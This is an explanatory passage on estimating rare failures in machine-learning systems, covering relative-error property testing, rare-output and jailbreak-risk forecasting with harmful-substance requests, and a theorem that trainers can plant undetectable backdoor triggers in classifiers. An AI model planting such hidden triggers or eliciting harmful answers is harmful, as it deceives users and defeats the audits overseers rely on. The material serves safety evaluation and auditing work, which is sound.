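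If any approved applicant has more than 20 zeros, the classifier is not monotone. Otherwise, each approved applicant has at most 20 neighbours to check. A classifier at relative distance ε or more from monotone has at least ε/2 violated edges per approved applicant, so each round rejects with probability at least ε/40. For ε = 10%, about 1,200 rounds are enough. Finding even one approved applicant by uniform sampling would take about a billion queries.

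Positive inputs alone are not enough to test most properties. For example, a rule that approves everyone fits any list of approvals. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for juntas of a particular form, such as small decision trees. Its tester discards every candidate rule that refuses some sampled positives, takes the remaining candidate with the fewest positives, and checks whether f also accepts that candidate's positives.

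In the table, N is the number of positive inputs, and entries without ε are for constant ε.

| Class | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | O(1/ε) | O(1/ε) |
| Decision lists | Õ(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε) |
| k-juntas | Õ(k/ε) | Õ(k/ε) |
| Rules with s lists of conditions | Õ(s/ε) | Polynomial in s/ε |
| Monotone functions | About √n | Between about (log N)^(2/3) and log N |
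| Weighted votes | Polynomial in 1/ε | At least about log n, at most polynomial in n/ε |

The result for rules with s lists comes from *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error*. Such rules are sensitive to small changes because deleting one condition from a list can double the number of positive inputs.

Weighted votes, or halfspaces, are the exception among these classes. Chen, De and colleagues (2026), in *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error*, proved that the number of queries must grow with the number of variables, although ordinary testing takes a constant number for each ε. Their hard examples accept only inputs that differ from a secret string in a few places. A few random accepted inputs don't reveal the whole string, so they don't show where to query next. The lower bound grows roughly with log n, where n is the number of variables. For a million variables,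 log₂ n is only about 20, so the bound alone doesn't imply that testing needs many queries, though the true number could be much higher.

*Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) gives a tester for Gaussian inputs whose number of queries doesn't depend on n, provided there is a good estimate of p, the share of positives. Its bound of log^13(1/p)/ε^14 exceeds 10^28 for p = one in a million and ε = 10%, even without the constant, so it is of theoretical interest only. If only a lower limit on p is known, the number of queries grows as √n.

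Whether relative-error testing is useful for studying failures depends on where the positives come from. If 1 means "the system fails", the tester needs random examples of failures, and a checker whose sample contains no failures has none. An incident log can supply some, and the tester could then check whether failures depend on only a few features of the input. But the theorems assume uniformly random positives, and people report some kinds of failure more readily than others.

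### Estimating rare behaviour beyond the sample

Some methods try to estimate how often a language model would do something that it has never done in the tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several on small models, where brute force could provide the right answers. They generated random inputs from eight specified distributions and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next one. For each model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies and picked 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. (At one in a billion, the "true" frequency rests on only about four occurrences.)

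Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. One group of methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that lead to the target token by calculating how each change to the input affects that token's score. Another method split the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

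Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still want to develop the second approach, because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that produce the behaviour. If it finds none, its estimate will probably be zero.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from prompts that come close to producing a harmful answer. A prompt that produces no harmful answer on one try may still produce one in 1,000 tries, and they called this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they calculated it from the probability the model gave to one specific harmful text, which avoids sampling thousands of answers. They then plotted the ten riskiest prompts on a scale where theory predicts a straight line, and extended the line.

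Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The tenfold increase in prompts reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

The tests used automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two older Anthropic models. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Such a forecast can show whether a risk is closer to one in 100 or one in a million, but it can't certify a precise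 limit.

The extrapolation also assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as those in use and that risk rises smoothly from the tested prompts to the untested ones. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always produces a harmful answer. A sample of 900 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the extrapolated line would not reflect the risk. Among 90,000 prompts, there is an 83% chance that at least one contains the phrase.

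Several methods published in 2026 instead estimate the probability that one fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers and corrects for the steering by importance sampling. This can show that an apparently safe prompt is risky when millions of people send it, but not how many other risky prompts exist. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a probability must refer to an explicit and reproducible distribution. A claim that a model misbehaves "once in a million times" therefore means little until the auditor specifies the distribution of prompts, answers, or both.

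### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a trigger, known only to the trainer, that changes its output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient algorithm that can only query the classifier has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the classifier differs from the honest version.

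This is a stronger obstacle than a low failure rate. In the earlier examples, better guesses about where to look could replace millions of random tests, but here no efficient way of choosing the queries helps, and there are no near misses for the forecasting methods to extrapolate from. For some training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues show that even reading the whole trained model doesn't reveal the trigger.

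The theorem shows what a trainer could do, but it is not evidence that any particular model contains a trigger. It also doesn't rule out defences that work without finding the trigger. If the model is meant to compute a parity, for example, self-correction returns the right value even on a triggered input, as long as such inputs are rare. Where no self-corrector exists, a user has to rely on evidence about who trained the model and how.

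### When checking the average is enough

Users often need to know only the average error rate. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort 10,000 returned parcels a day, and redirecting a missorted parcel costs two dollars. If 299 random parcels are all sorted correctly, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missorted, and so that mistakes cost less than 200 dollars a day. Mistakes of a kind too rare to appear in the sample are no more expensive, at two dollars each. Staff notice the errors and can undo them, and within a day the shop has far more data than the test provided.

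This stops being true if the mistakes affect the same people. If every parcel from one village gets lost, the total cost may be small while nobody in the village gets a refund. The shop then needs a separate limit for each group it cares about.

Random sampling also fails when a single mistake is too many, as with an agent that can permanently delete a hospital's records. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in the next N uses is at most δ, a checker needs about 3N/δ tests with no failures. For a million uses and δ = 1%, that is 300 million tests, or 300 for every use.

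When testing on that scale is impossible, the designer can try to limit the harm from each failure. The agent could move records to an archive instead of deleting them, or wait for a person to approve each deletion. In the AISI incident, the malicious code did no damage because the project's maintainer reviewed and rejected it.
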